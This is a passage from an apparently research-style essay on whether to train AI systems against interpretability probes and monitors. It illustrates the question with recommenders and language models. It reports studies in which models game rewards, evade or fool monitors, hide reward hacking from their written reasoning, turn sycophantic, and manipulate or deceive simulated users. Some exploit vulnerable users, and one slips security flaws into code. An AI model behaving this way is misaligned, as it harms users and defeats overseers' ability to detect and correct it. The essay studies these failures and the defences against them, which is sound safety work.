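Another experiment dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. The model's activations did not shift, but in some runs it still cheated in ways the probe missed. The unflagged responses kept their full reward, so training continued to favour them.

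Monitors with random errors did better than the real ones. Wong and colleagues simulated them by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, which left the model no pattern to exploit. Even a monitor that was right only 70 per cent of the time did at least as well as the real monitors, which had been at least that accurate before training. The real monitors made their errors on particular kinds of response, and training could move the model toward those responses.

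The random monitors also make it easy to work out when cheating earns more than an honest attempt. If the monitor is right 90 per cent of the time, a successful cheat earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. The model could solve about 35 per cent of the problems when cheating usually rose sharply, so an honest attempt earned more, about 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. With a solve rate of 10 per cent, it would earn only 0.5, less than cheating. This fits another reported result, from runs without a monitor. On the standard problems, which the model could solve 20 per cent of the time before training, it cheated in every run. On an easier set, where the starting rate was 49 per cent, it cheated in only 60 per cent of runs.

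Evasive behaviour also worked against monitors that were not used in training. In three runs where a language model judged cheating, its accuracy fell by 43 per cent. The accuracy of three other judges on the same runs fell by 30 to 34 per cent. Text that misleads one reader is apparently likely to mislead another, so a second monitor kept out of training is a less independent check than it seems.

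### When agreeing is the easier reward

A second environment from Wong and colleagues more closely resembles how an AI treats users. The model answered medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. A correct answer earned 1 point, and an incorrect answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5. The model still became more sycophantic, and a simple probe penalty did not reduce its sycophancy.

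Wong and colleagues call sycophancy a suboptimal strategy here, which would be true for a perfect doctor but wasn't for the model before training, when it was right only about 25 per cent of the time on these questions. When a patient suggests a wrong diagnosis, agreeing reliably earns 0.5, while trying to give the correct answer earns 1 only if the model gets it right. Agreeing therefore earns more on average when the model is right less than half the time.

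With a lower cutoff, easier questions and flagged answers left out of training, sycophancy fell to the level of a model trained without the half-point for agreeing, and performance dropped by only 1.2 percentage points. A preference probe would be harder to improve this way, because here the researchers had a physician's reference answer for every question.

### Readings that rise by themselves

Even without training, selecting outputs by an internal measurement can make it stop tracking what it stands for. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a small experiment with Octo, a model that controls a simulated robot. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into many separate features, to find features associated with success at the robot's tasks. It then generated several candidate sequences of movements and carried out the ones that scored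 highest on those features.

The chosen movements scored far higher than randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as with random choices. Under its normal controller, it had succeeded in all four. Four episodes are too few to estimate how much harm the selection did, but they show that an internal score can rise a lot without any visible benefit, even though nobody had trained the network to distort it.

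Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found something similar in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project on a small language model solving arithmetic puzzles. A linear probe could identify the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward. Likewise, a preference probe could be accurate on the posts a recommender shows today but unreliable on the posts it would choose to get a better reading from the probe.

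### Manipulating simulated users

The most direct evidence on manipulation comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters over several rounds. In each round, they collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the latest version's replies from other language models playing users, then trained it on those ratings. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, politics and advice about risky behaviour.

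The starting model had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these settings. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It could discover such replies only through random sampling, but their rarity at the start did not stop it from learning them, probably because slightly more indulgent replies already earned slightly better ratings.

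In one version of the personal-problem conversations, only users whose background information described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement. The other users were described as independent. Even when the susceptible users made up 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat everyone else appropriately. This kind of influence is hard to see in an average. If a recommender shifts the tastes of 2 per cent of its users by 5 units and leaves the rest alone, a preference probe's average reading changes by only 0.1.

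Williams and colleagues then added safeguards. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the personal-problem conversations, even when that data made up 75 per cent of the training set. But it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers also had another language model veto harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but even there the model could learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the veto.

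Rerouting was clearest in the booking conversations. With the veto in place, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the trip. This also avoided a bad rating, but was harder to recognise than lying. The veto model read text rather than activations, and it removed conversations without penalising them, but the same reasoning applies to a probe that detects only some kinds of influence.

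It is less certain how much these results show about influence on preferences. In most of the conversations, the model exploited what users already wanted or could not see. The conversations about risky behaviour come closest to showing a change in preferences, because those users were undecided. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead, and those who did gave better ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, and they did not test for lasting changes in users' preferences.

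### Later work on simulated audiences and hidden goals

The main weakness of this evidence is still its reliance on simulated users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) study models that compete for simulated audiences. They argue that language models now imitate people well enough in experiments that results from simulations could plausibly transfer to reality. This is a reason to take such results seriously, but it doesn't replace measuring real people.

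In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 existing assistants without training them. In simulated customer-service chats, they gave each assistant a hidden instruction to promote an option that it would not normally recommend. Fourteen of the 15 followed the instruction, and 12 used a customer's distress or money troubles as an argument for the option. Among the nine open models, such exploitation was 10.4 percentage points more likely when the customer said money was tight than when the customer said it was no problem, after allowing for how the assistants behaved without the instruction. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the option in at most 2.1 per cent of replies.

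The study shows that many models can already write replies of this kind, so they would not have to learn how during training. The assistants were following instructions, though, so the study does not show that training on ratings would produce the same behaviour.

Jiang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues with human participants. GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of participants choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, but participants still rated them as helpful. If that is typical, users will not give lower ratings for influence that the probe misses.

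### Which conditions carry over to preferences

A high true positive rate will be harder to reach for influence than for lies. Cundy and Gleave could label a lie by comparing an answer with the facts the assistant had been given. To label influence on a preference, someone would have to know what the user would have wanted without that influence. Jiang and colleagues' best detectors were right 79 per cent of the time about whether an assistant's push exploited what a customer had disclosed, and did worse on vulnerabilities absent from their training data. Those detectors only had to recognise the attempt in the text, which is easier than telling whether a preference changed.

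The KL penalty helps only if the starting model is harmless. A recommender already trained on years of clicks may not be, and the penalty would then preserve its existing influence. A limit on average divergence can also leave room for targeting. Suppose a model initially pushes susceptible users in 1 per cent of its replies to them, and after training does so in every reply, while its behaviour toward everyone else stays the same. Measured over whole replies, the divergence for those users is ln 100, or about 4.6. If they make up 2 per cent of all users, the average is about 0.09, which is below the target of 0.15 that Hollinsworth and colleagues used.

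Limited exploration is also less reassuring than the DPO results suggest. Cundy and Gleave trained with DPO once, on answers written in advance. Williams and colleagues also trained on stored conversations but collected new ones after every round, which was enough for manipulation to develop. Recommenders similarly learn from their own recent recommendations. They also choose from existing catalogues, so they can be rewarded for showing a post that shifts people's tastes without having to write it first.

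The reward for honest behaviour may matter most. Every question in DolusChat had a truthful answer that earned a respectable score, so a model could stop lying and still score reasonably well. The equivalent for a recommender is showing a post that suits the user's current tastes. Such a post may well earn more clicks in a single day than one that cultivates a new taste, but the comparison changes over longer periods because a new taste can keep producing clicks.

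Suppose a post that shifts a user's taste costs the recommender *d* clicks today, compared with the best honest post, but brings in *g* extra clicks on each of the next *T* days. The shift pays if *gT* is greater than *d*. If training removes credit for the share *q* of the shift that a probe detects, the honest post wins only if

q > 1 − d/(gT)

With *d* = 1 and *g* = 0.1, the honest post scores higher over a week even without a probe, and the two posts tie over ten days. For the honest post to score higher over 30 days, the probe must detect more than 67 per cent of the shift, and over a year more than 97 per cent. A probe that is good enough for a system scored on this week's clicks could therefore fail in one scored on yearly engagement.

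The comparison also differs between users. The programming model cheated more on problems it could not solve. Similarly, a recommender gains most from changing a user's tastes when it has little that fits their current ones. People with unusual interests would then be the most likely targets, and a probe fitted mostly to other users may be least accurate for them.

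## The warning against training on interpretability signals, and the replies

Some AI safety researchers oppose any use of probe readings in training. Developers need the same probe to check whether a model is manipulating people, and these researchers expect that training against it would make it useless for that.

### The argument and its premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He wrote that optimizing against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

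Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He says developers should train a model only on its output, not on the techniques they use to examine how it produced that output, because they need those techniques to detect misbehavior. He applies the rule to indirect uses too, such as repairing only the faulty training tasks that a monitor has flagged, because any cheating the monitor missed continues to earn rewards.

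The argument seems to need four premises:

1. Some harmful behaviour gives a good reading.
2. Training finds that behaviour, or a way to hide it, more readily than it finds harmless behaviour.
3. Training against the detector makes it less useful for checking the result.
4. Developers have no other check good enough to replace it.

A preference probe almost certainly misses some influence, because it reads only part of what a model represents about its user. How readily training leads the model to use that undetected influence varies much more. In training with lie detectors, the outcome depended on how many lies the detector caught, how far the model could move from its starting behaviour and how freely it explored.

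The damage to the probe depends on how its score is used in training. In Fel and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the original probe's accuracy fell almost to chance when gradients passed through it, but stayed fairly high when its score affected only the reward. Mowshowitz's rule forbids both designs.

Developers can also learn about preferences by asking users what they want, or by comparing users with people who received random recommendations. But these checks are slow, and someone whose tastes have already shifted may sincerely report the new ones.

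The warning is also harder to apply to preferences, because Yudkowsky was writing about thoughts that a model ought not to have, whereas a recommender needs to represent its users' tastes. Penalizing that representation mostly creates pressure to hide it. If the penalty is instead on how much the probe's reading changes after a recommendation, the recommender can lower it by influencing people less. Training against the probe therefore offers the benefit in Yudkowsky's trade-off only if the penalty targets the recommender's influence on users rather than its knowledge of them.

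### Evidence from written reasoning

The warning became prominent through experiments on chains of thought, the reasoning text that many language models now write before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied whether a second model could catch cheating by reading this text, and what happened when they trained the first model against the second.

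The researchers began with one of OpenAI's most advanced models at the time, which was learning to write code that passed a set of tests. It had found two ways to cheat on nearly any task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and raising an error that made the testing software skip them. A simple text search could find both afterwards, so the researchers knew which attempts involved cheating. A monitor built on GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 60 per cent of this cheating when it read only the stronger model's actions and outputs, and 95 per cent when it also read that model's reasoning.

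The training experiment used a less capable model that could edit the tests but was instructed not to. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed once the edits were undone. Under ordinary training, the model cheated more and more and wrote openly about it. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught nearly all of the cheating.

Baker and colleagues then changed the reward so that the model also had to avoid triggering the monitor. This model solved more problems honestly and cheated less than the first, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one example, the model discussed sensible ways to fix the problem in its reasoning, then edited a test to make it pass.

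A hypothetical example shows why people disagree about such a result. Suppose the ordinary model cheats on 60 tasks in 100 and the monitor catches 57, while the penalized model cheats on 30 and the monitor catches none. Total cheating has halved, but undetected cheating has risen from 3 tasks to 30. The penalty made things worse if the developer would have acted on the 57 alarms, but it helped if nobody would have. The same is true of a recommender whose developer can either use a preference probe for monitoring or train against it.

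Early in training, the penalty increased honest solutions without increasing cheating. A developer could therefore stop at the right moment, but only with a way to measure cheating that doesn't rely on the monitor. Baker and colleagues could measure it by undoing the edits to the tests, whereas nobody can restore a user's earlier tastes to see what they would have clicked on.

Their monitor was also unusual in that it could not see the model's actions. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reports Josh Levy's objection that this made hiding the easiest solution, because the model could keep cheating and just stop writing about it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such simple cheating worked only because the monitor did not check actions. A probe at a single layer may have a similar weakness if the model can use information about user preferences that the layer doesn't contain.

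The same essay describes an Anthropic experiment in which broader monitoring worked better. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to slip security flaws into code. The model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws when trained against a monitor that saw only the final code, and to argue that the flaw was harmless when trained against one that also read its reasoning. When researchers trained it against both monitors at once, it could no longer use its reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning.

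Google has since found a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, and uses it to explain why Google does not penalize that reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which come from a small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

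If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks that the reasoning mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The words themselves became much rarer, so the model presumably also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, these words stayed about as common throughout, which suggests that the penalty made them rarer.

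### Training on outputs, and accidents

Mowshowitz's rule allows training on outputs, but even this can affect the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) identifies two ways this can happen. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalize to writing safe-looking reasoning. And since each word depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning that led to it. The paper's two countermeasures left the reasoning easier to monitor and improved performance on the task.

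A preference probe has the same problem. Leaving the probe out of training means the model isn't deliberately trained against it, but ordinary training can still shift the probe's readings, so it may no longer work afterwards.

Companies have also broken the rule accidentally. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two earlier models. At OpenAI, some models that graded responses during training had access to the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5 per cent of responses. OpenAI found no clear effect on the grades or on a general measure of how well monitors could read the reasoning.

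Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion, but points out that averages could hide a rare change. If the model had revealed a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of the affected responses, and the graders had marked down only those, the model could have learned to stop mentioning the goal without noticeably changing the overall measure.

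### How activations differ from written reasoning

Written reasoning is text that the model samples, so reinforcement learning acts on it directly. If *c* is the reasoning and *y* the answer, then

log π(c, y) = log π(c) + log π(y | c)

Policy-gradient training multiplies the gradient of both terms by the score. If the score includes a penalty on the reasoning, training directly lowers the probability of writing *c*.

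Activations have no such term, because the model doesn't sample them; its weights and the text determine them. The danger may therefore be smaller than Baker and colleagues' result suggests for a probe whose output enters only the reward. But it could be larger when gradients also pass through the probe and change the activations directly.

A model can also leave a thought out of its reasoning more easily than it can leave information out of its activations. Ryan Greenblatt, writing in Redwood Research's post on the Anthropic errors, thinks that training against the reasoning mostly changes a model's tendency to write down thoughts it doesn't need to write down. If a model leaves its plan out of the text, even a better reader of the text may not find it. But a recommender that uses someone's tastes must represent them in its activations. It can only change how it represents them, and a refit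 probe may then find them again.

A model learns the meanings of words from human writing. Baker and colleagues think this is why useful reasoning tends to be readable, though they warn that enough reinforcement learning could change that. A direction in the activations gets its meaning only from how later layers use it, so it has no comparable tie to human language.

### Proxies and the easiest path

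In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda argues that the warning would apply to all training, because all training optimizes some proxy for good behaviour. Developers already train on a model's outputs, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to accept that but forbid training on internals. He thinks whether developers should do so depends on facts that researchers have yet to establish. He defends research into the method but doesn't claim that developers should use it on their most advanced models now.

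Nanda also argues that gradient descent usually finds the easiest solution available. If a model can do well on a task only by defeating the probe, the probe has to be very robust. But if harmless behaviour would do nearly as well, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than that behaviour is to learn. He says his own work on deleting unwanted concepts during fine-tuning somewhat supports this.

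Whether a recommender meets this condition depends on how much it gains from influencing people, so a probe that is robust enough for one recommender could be useless for another. In the earlier example, a post that shifts someone's taste loses one click today and brings in 0.1 extra clicks a day afterwards. Suppose the recommender can evade the probe only by choosing less suitable posts, which loses another 5 clicks. Over a month, the shift gains 2 clicks before that loss is counted, so evading the probe isn't worthwhile. Over a year, it gains 35.5, far more than the 5 lost to evasion.

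The easiest solution can also change as training continues. Baker and colleagues' model at first avoided the monitor by cheating less, and later learned to fool it. Mowshowitz thinks this is the usual order, because fooling the monitor scores best but is harder to discover. If so, we can use Nanda's argument to predict which solution a model will learn first, but not whether it will keep that solution. With further training, the model may drop the harmless solution unless it also scores about as well as the evasive one.

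Nanda expects training on internals to work best when it shapes how a model generalizes, usually by choosing between solutions that fit the training data about equally well. A recommender scored on clicks is a harder case, because the score rewards influencing users. The path-specific objective would help by removing some of that reward, but any influence the probe misses would still be rewarded. Steven Byrnes, who defends training on internals under narrow conditions, wants the signal to shape a system's desires but not its beliefs.

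*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes findings by Kaufmann and colleagues, who offer a way to predict, before training, whether a reward will make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. They split the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the written reasoning, and check whether the two are aligned, unrelated or in conflict. Conflicting rewards made the reasoning harder to monitor and were also hard to optimize. By analogy, a penalty on representing users' tastes conflicts with a reward for predicting their clicks.

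### Checking a model without training against the probe

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), Matt MacDermott accepts most of the warning but argues that a detector is still useful, because developers who detect a problem can discard the model and train another by a different method. He compares two people who want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and probably finds someone who speaks French. The other advertises the prize and the sentence in advance, and probably finds someone who has looked up the translation.

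His numerical example fits recommenders well. Suppose there are 1,000 possible ways to train one, of which 100 produce a recommender that leaves preferences alone and 900 produce one that manipulates them. A probe-based test passes 90 per cent of the harmless recommenders and 10 per cent of the manipulative ones, which is 90 of each. If a developer tries methods at random until a recommender passes, the chance that it is harmless is therefore 50 per cent. Getting a pass takes between five and six attempts on average.

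Suppose the developer instead penalizes recommenders for failing the test, and any failing recommender can pass after a small change to its weights. All 1,000 will pass but only 100 will be harmless, so passing is no longer evidence that a recommender is harmless.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* objects that training against the test might also make some manipulative recommenders harmless. Of the 900 manipulative recommenders, 810 would have failed the test. The result depends on how many of those 810 become harmless through training and how many only learn to pass.

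| Use of the test | Recommenders that pass | Harmless ones among them | Chance that a passing one is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking only | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| Training, none repaired | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Training, half repaired | 1,000 | 505 | 50.5% |
| Training, 80 per cent repaired | 1,000 | 748 | 74.8% |

Training beats checking if it repairs more than about 49 per cent of the recommenders that would have failed. The essay puts the general point in terms of odds:

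odds of harmless after a pass = [P(pass | harmless) / P(pass | manipulative)] × odds of harmless before the test

When the developer uses the test only to check recommenders, the ratio is 9 and the prior odds are 1 to 9, which gives even odds. If training makes every recommender pass, the ratio falls to 1, and training has to improve the prior odds ninefold to get back to even odds. The lie-detector experiments suggest that a very sensitive detector might achieve this and a weak one probably would not. But a developer who trains against the test can no longer find out which has happened.

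Checking also has limits. If only 1 per cent of training methods produce harmless recommenders, and harmless recommenders pass a weaker test only twice as often as manipulative ones, a pass raises the chance that a recommender is harmless to just 2 per cent. Both essays also recognize that real attempts are not independent. In the extreme case, a single shared cause makes either all of the methods work or none of them. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they all work, and the first recommender fails the test but the second passes, the chance that the second is harmless is only 10 per cent, because the first failure counts against it too. After two failures and a pass, the chance is about 1 per cent. Recommenders scored on long-term clicks do share a cause of this kind, and retraining one with a new random seed does not remove it.

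The advantage of checking also shrinks if each attempt builds on the last. MacDermott's calculation assumes that failed models have no effect on later ones, but in population-based training, each round starts from the models that scored best. A preference probe used to choose those models would put selection pressure on recommenders even if it were not part of any gradient or reward.

Baker and colleagues compared a model trained against the monitor with an ordinary model whose solutions were only checked by it. They let each model try a task up to 32 times and kept the first solution that the monitor accepted. Early in training, cheating was equally common among the accepted solutions of both models. From about a quarter of the way through, it rose quickly for the model trained against the monitor and stayed low for the ordinary model. However, by midway through training, the ordinary model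 often failed to produce any solution that the monitor accepted in 32 attempts.

### Keeping a detector in reserve

Bronson Schoen, commenting on Nanda's essay, rejects the comparison between outputs and internals. If developers train on a model's behaviour, they can still check its reasoning, and then its activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the training may have improved the model or hidden the evidence, and they have no deeper level to check. Schoen therefore thinks developers must keep at least one detector out of training. He also expects companies to use any profitable method until someone proves that it hides misbehaviour, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

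Nanda replies that there are many ways to read a model's internals. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear ones may still work, as may tools that answer questions about activations in ordinary language. This reply is weaker if training that defeats one detector also defeats the others. Refit probes often recovered information that the original probe could no longer detect after training. But when Wong and colleagues' models changed their text in ways that fooled one judge, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell almost as much.

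A reserve probe for preferences could easily share the blind spots of the one in training. If researchers fit both to the same labels, and those labels come from people stating what they like, both may miss tastes that users never mention. The reserve probe also has to stay out of training, and the accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI show that developers can train on a signal they meant to keep out. To check for this with written reasoning, Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of responses and seeing whether the reward changes. Developers could do the same with a probe's reading.

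Nanda worries more about refitting the training probe every 100 steps or so than about keeping it fixed. He thinks a new probe would probably still work after training against a fixed one, while repeated refitting could teach a model to represent things in ways that no simple probe can read. A commenter replies that a model that has moved information to another linear direction once will probably do so again, so each refit carries the same risk as before. Nanda thinks the repeated pressure would eventually make the model unreadable. Fel and colleagues' toy network did eventually use a nonlinear code under repeated erasure, though some re-aimed penalties on their image model seem to have removed the information altogether.

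The two sides also disagree about how much developers could lose. When Nanda wrote the essay, he trusted no existing lie detector and thought that probes for catching misuse were the only use of model internals that had proved important. He also lists as an open question whether training against a probe would break other tools, such as those that answer questions about activations in ordinary language. If it does, a developer who penalizes one preference reading could also break decoders like those of Choi and colleagues, which offer another way to find out what a model believes about its users.

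## Training designs and tests that guard against rerouting

Developers can train on a probe's reading of user preferences while limiting what the training can change. For example, they can take the reading from a frozen copy of the model, or prevent the reward from updating the weights that represent the user. Most such designs make re-encoding harder but do less to stop an agent from changing its behaviour.

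### Reading a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model in RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), their method for handling false claims. The model, Gemma-3-12B, writes a long answer to a factual question. One probe marks the claims in the answer, and a second estimates whether each is a hallucination, meaning a false claim stated as fact. When the second probe flags a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it and writes a short note. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections, and their scores supply most of the reward. During training, these grading probes read the frozen copy's activations as it processes the note.

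After about 360 training steps, the rate of hallucinations on 999 held-out questions was 58 per cent lower. This is the result for the whole system, in which probes choose where to intervene and pick the best of 32 candidate notes. Ten points of the reduction came from the model making fewer false claims without help. Another 35 came from inserting the notes while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from repairing the flagged claims. Prasad and colleagues report in a post for their company, Goodfire, that inserting notes also reduced hallucinations in the rest of the untrained model's answers, by 24.9 points, so training accounts for much less than the full 58 per cent.

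The grading probes still worked after training. In a test with one random seed, the notes they selected succeeded about as often when the probes read the trained model's activations instead of the copy's. The post concludes that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing representations. But the reward never depended on the trained model's own activations, so hiding information from the probes would not have increased it. The result shows that little drift occurred as a by-product of training. It doesn't show what would happen if hiding information were rewarded. Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimization might lead to evasion.

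Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the model had reduced its errors by making fewer claims. It made 63.4 claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before. In blind comparisons, the language model Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9 per cent of the time. Gemini also judged which claims were false, both for fitting the probes and for the final evaluation, so the evaluation could miss errors that Gemini made in both roles. The researchers audited samples by hand to reduce that risk.

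Running the lie detector on a frozen copy of the original model gave Cundy and Gleave much less protection than RLFR got. Some of their trained models still lied on more than 85 per cent of questions. The rewards probably explain much of the difference. RLFR's reward favoured false claims only when the probes made mistakes, while Cundy and Gleave's simulated raters gave higher rewards to undetected lies. Rewarding a recommender for clicks is closer to Cundy and Gleave's setup, because influencing users can bring more clicks.

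To adapt the design to preferences, developers would run the copy on a post or a conversation and use a probe to read the copy's prediction of how much the user's tastes will change. The policy, which chooses what to show, cannot change how the copy encodes information, but it can still find posts whose influence the copy underestimates. It may also learn things about users that the copy has not learned. If the policy finds a new way to shape tastes, its own activations may represent the expected effect, but the probe reads only the copy's less informed estimate.

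The copy also goes out of date. In the earlier example, where a shifted taste is rewarded over 30 days, the honest post scores higher only if the probe detects more than 67 per cent of the shift. Suppose a new copy detects 90 per cent, and that share falls by 3 percentage points a month as content and users change. After eight months it detects only 66 per cent, and the manipulative post scores higher again.

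Replacing the copy with a newer version of the policy would bring in any changes training had made to the activations. Developers could instead update the old copy on recent clicks, but those clicks come from people the policy has already influenced, so the copy might learn to treat their shifted tastes as normal. Giving a small group of users recommendations from a default policy would provide cleaner data, but those users might get worse recommendations.

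### Separating prediction from reward

A second design lets the model of the user keep learning, but only from its prediction errors. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, defends this approach while accepting the usual warning for language models, where the reward trains the same weights that produce the activations the probe reads. He thinks the human brain updates its beliefs and desires separately, using prediction errors for beliefs and reward for desires. As a simplification, he describes desires as a linear function that scores how good a thought or plan is.

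Compassion is his example of a reward that depends on beliefs. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. On his account, that reward changes what they want but does not directly change the beliefs that triggered it. If an AI worked this way, gradients from the reward would not train its learned world model to hide information from a probe.

In the two-number model of re-encoding, the loss was (1 − *a* − *b*)² + λ*a*², where the probe reads *a* and misses *b*. Byrnes's design updates *a* and *b* using only the first term, the prediction error. That error is zero at the starting point (1, 0), so the signal stays where the probe can read it, however heavily the reward penalizes the reading.

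But prediction doesn't keep the signal there, since any *a* and *b* that add up to 1 predict equally well. Suppose users' tastes become stronger and the signal the model has to carry grows from 1 to 1.4. The gradient raises *a* and *b* by the same amount, so the model ends at (1.2, 0.2), and the probe misses a seventh of the signal. The policy can exploit this gap even though nothing pushed the model to evade the probe.

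Byrnes corrected his argument in February 2026. Suppose the system already contains two plans for deceiving people, one that triggers the probe and one that does not. Prediction training won't create or favour the second plan, but if the agent happens to carry it out, the reward will make it more likely. Plans that go partway toward it may also earn slightly more reward, so training could reach it gradually. The design removes the direct pressure to re-encode but still allows behavioural rerouting. Byrnes still considers the design less obviously doomed than training ordinary language models against probes, though he does not claim that it will work.

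Byrnes suggests that something similar happens in people. He thinks some autistic adults learn to avoid eye contact because their innate reaction to it is overwhelming. They may understand perfectly well that someone is angry but not have the automatic reaction that this understanding triggers in others.

A recommender's policy can also affect its user model through data, because the user model learns from the posts the policy chooses. If the policy always repeats a topic, the user model never learns what happens without the repetition and may underestimate its effect. When later readings count toward the reward, training can favour a policy that prevents the user model from learning this effect, even though no reward gradient reaches that model. Showing some posts at random would give the user model a better chance of learning it.

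The separation also works only if the policy is simple. A large policy network with access to the user's history could learn its own representation of the user's tastes, in weights that the reward trains but the probe doesn't read. A linear policy couldn't do this, because it only assigns weights to features that the user model already contains.

### Gradient routing

Recommenders can use separate networks for prediction and choice, but a language model uses many of the same weights for both. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests separating them with gradient routing, which controls the weights that each training example can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, describe a simple way to do this. They replace a layer's output *h* with

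m·h + (1 − m)·stop(h)

where stop(*h*) has the same value as *h* but blocks its gradient. The sum equals *h* whatever *m* is, so the model's output doesn't change. When *m* = 0, no gradient passes back through this layer for that example.

In Byrnes's design, *m* would be 1 for prediction errors and 0 for rewards at the boundary of the user model. The commenter isn't sure whether language models have separate weights for beliefs and desires, or whether developers could create them without reducing performance. It is also unclear whether training on the reward would still optimize against the probe less directly.

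Developers can at least create separate parts of a model for different subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules to language models and trained each mainly on one subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Removing a module made the model much worse at that subject but preserved most of its other abilities. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the resulting models performed similarly to models trained without the removed subject. Although developers can label a document as virology, they have no comparable label for the part of an update that changes what a model believes about a user rather than how it acts on that belief.

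The separation can also make training less efficient. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared ways of removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. A model trained with the original form of gradient routing finished with roughly the same losses that a model trained on filtered data had reached after 20 per cent of its training.

Gradient routing can also help by separating good behaviour from bad. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to one kind of square in a grid and avoid another, though the reward could tell the kinds apart only in some episodes. An ordinary agent learned to avoid the wrong squares when the reward could identify them and to walk to them otherwise. With gradient routing, a separate part of the network learned to reach each kind. An agent using only the part for the right squares did better than the ordinary agent, even when the reward could identify just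 1 per cent of squares. Cloud and colleagues stress that this was a simple, narrow setting.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) extends the idea to language models. Its method, GRAFT, adds two small sets of weights to a model. Responses that a monitor flags update only one set, while other responses update both. The developers delete the first set after training. The monitor doesn't lower the reward for flagged responses, so the model gets no extra reward for cheating in ways the monitor misses.

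GRAFT was tested on arithmetic puzzles with a model of eight billion parameters. The model could cheat in three ways, and the monitor detected only one. Penalizing flagged responses made the model give up the detectable cheat and use another on about 26 per cent of attempts. With GRAFT, the model used the detectable cheat on up to 38 per cent of attempts, but deleting the temporary weights removed nearly all cheating. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the remaining model's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Without routing, the same procedure left cheating at roughly 22 per cent.

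The earlier chatbot example shows how routing could work for preferences. With a probe penalty and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1), nearly every reply became a hidden push on the user's preferences. With routing, obvious and hidden pushes both score 2 and plain replies still score 1, so obvious pushes still outnumber hidden ones by 49 to 1, as they did originally. The probe flags 98 per cent of the pushes, and training on those replies updates only the temporary weights.

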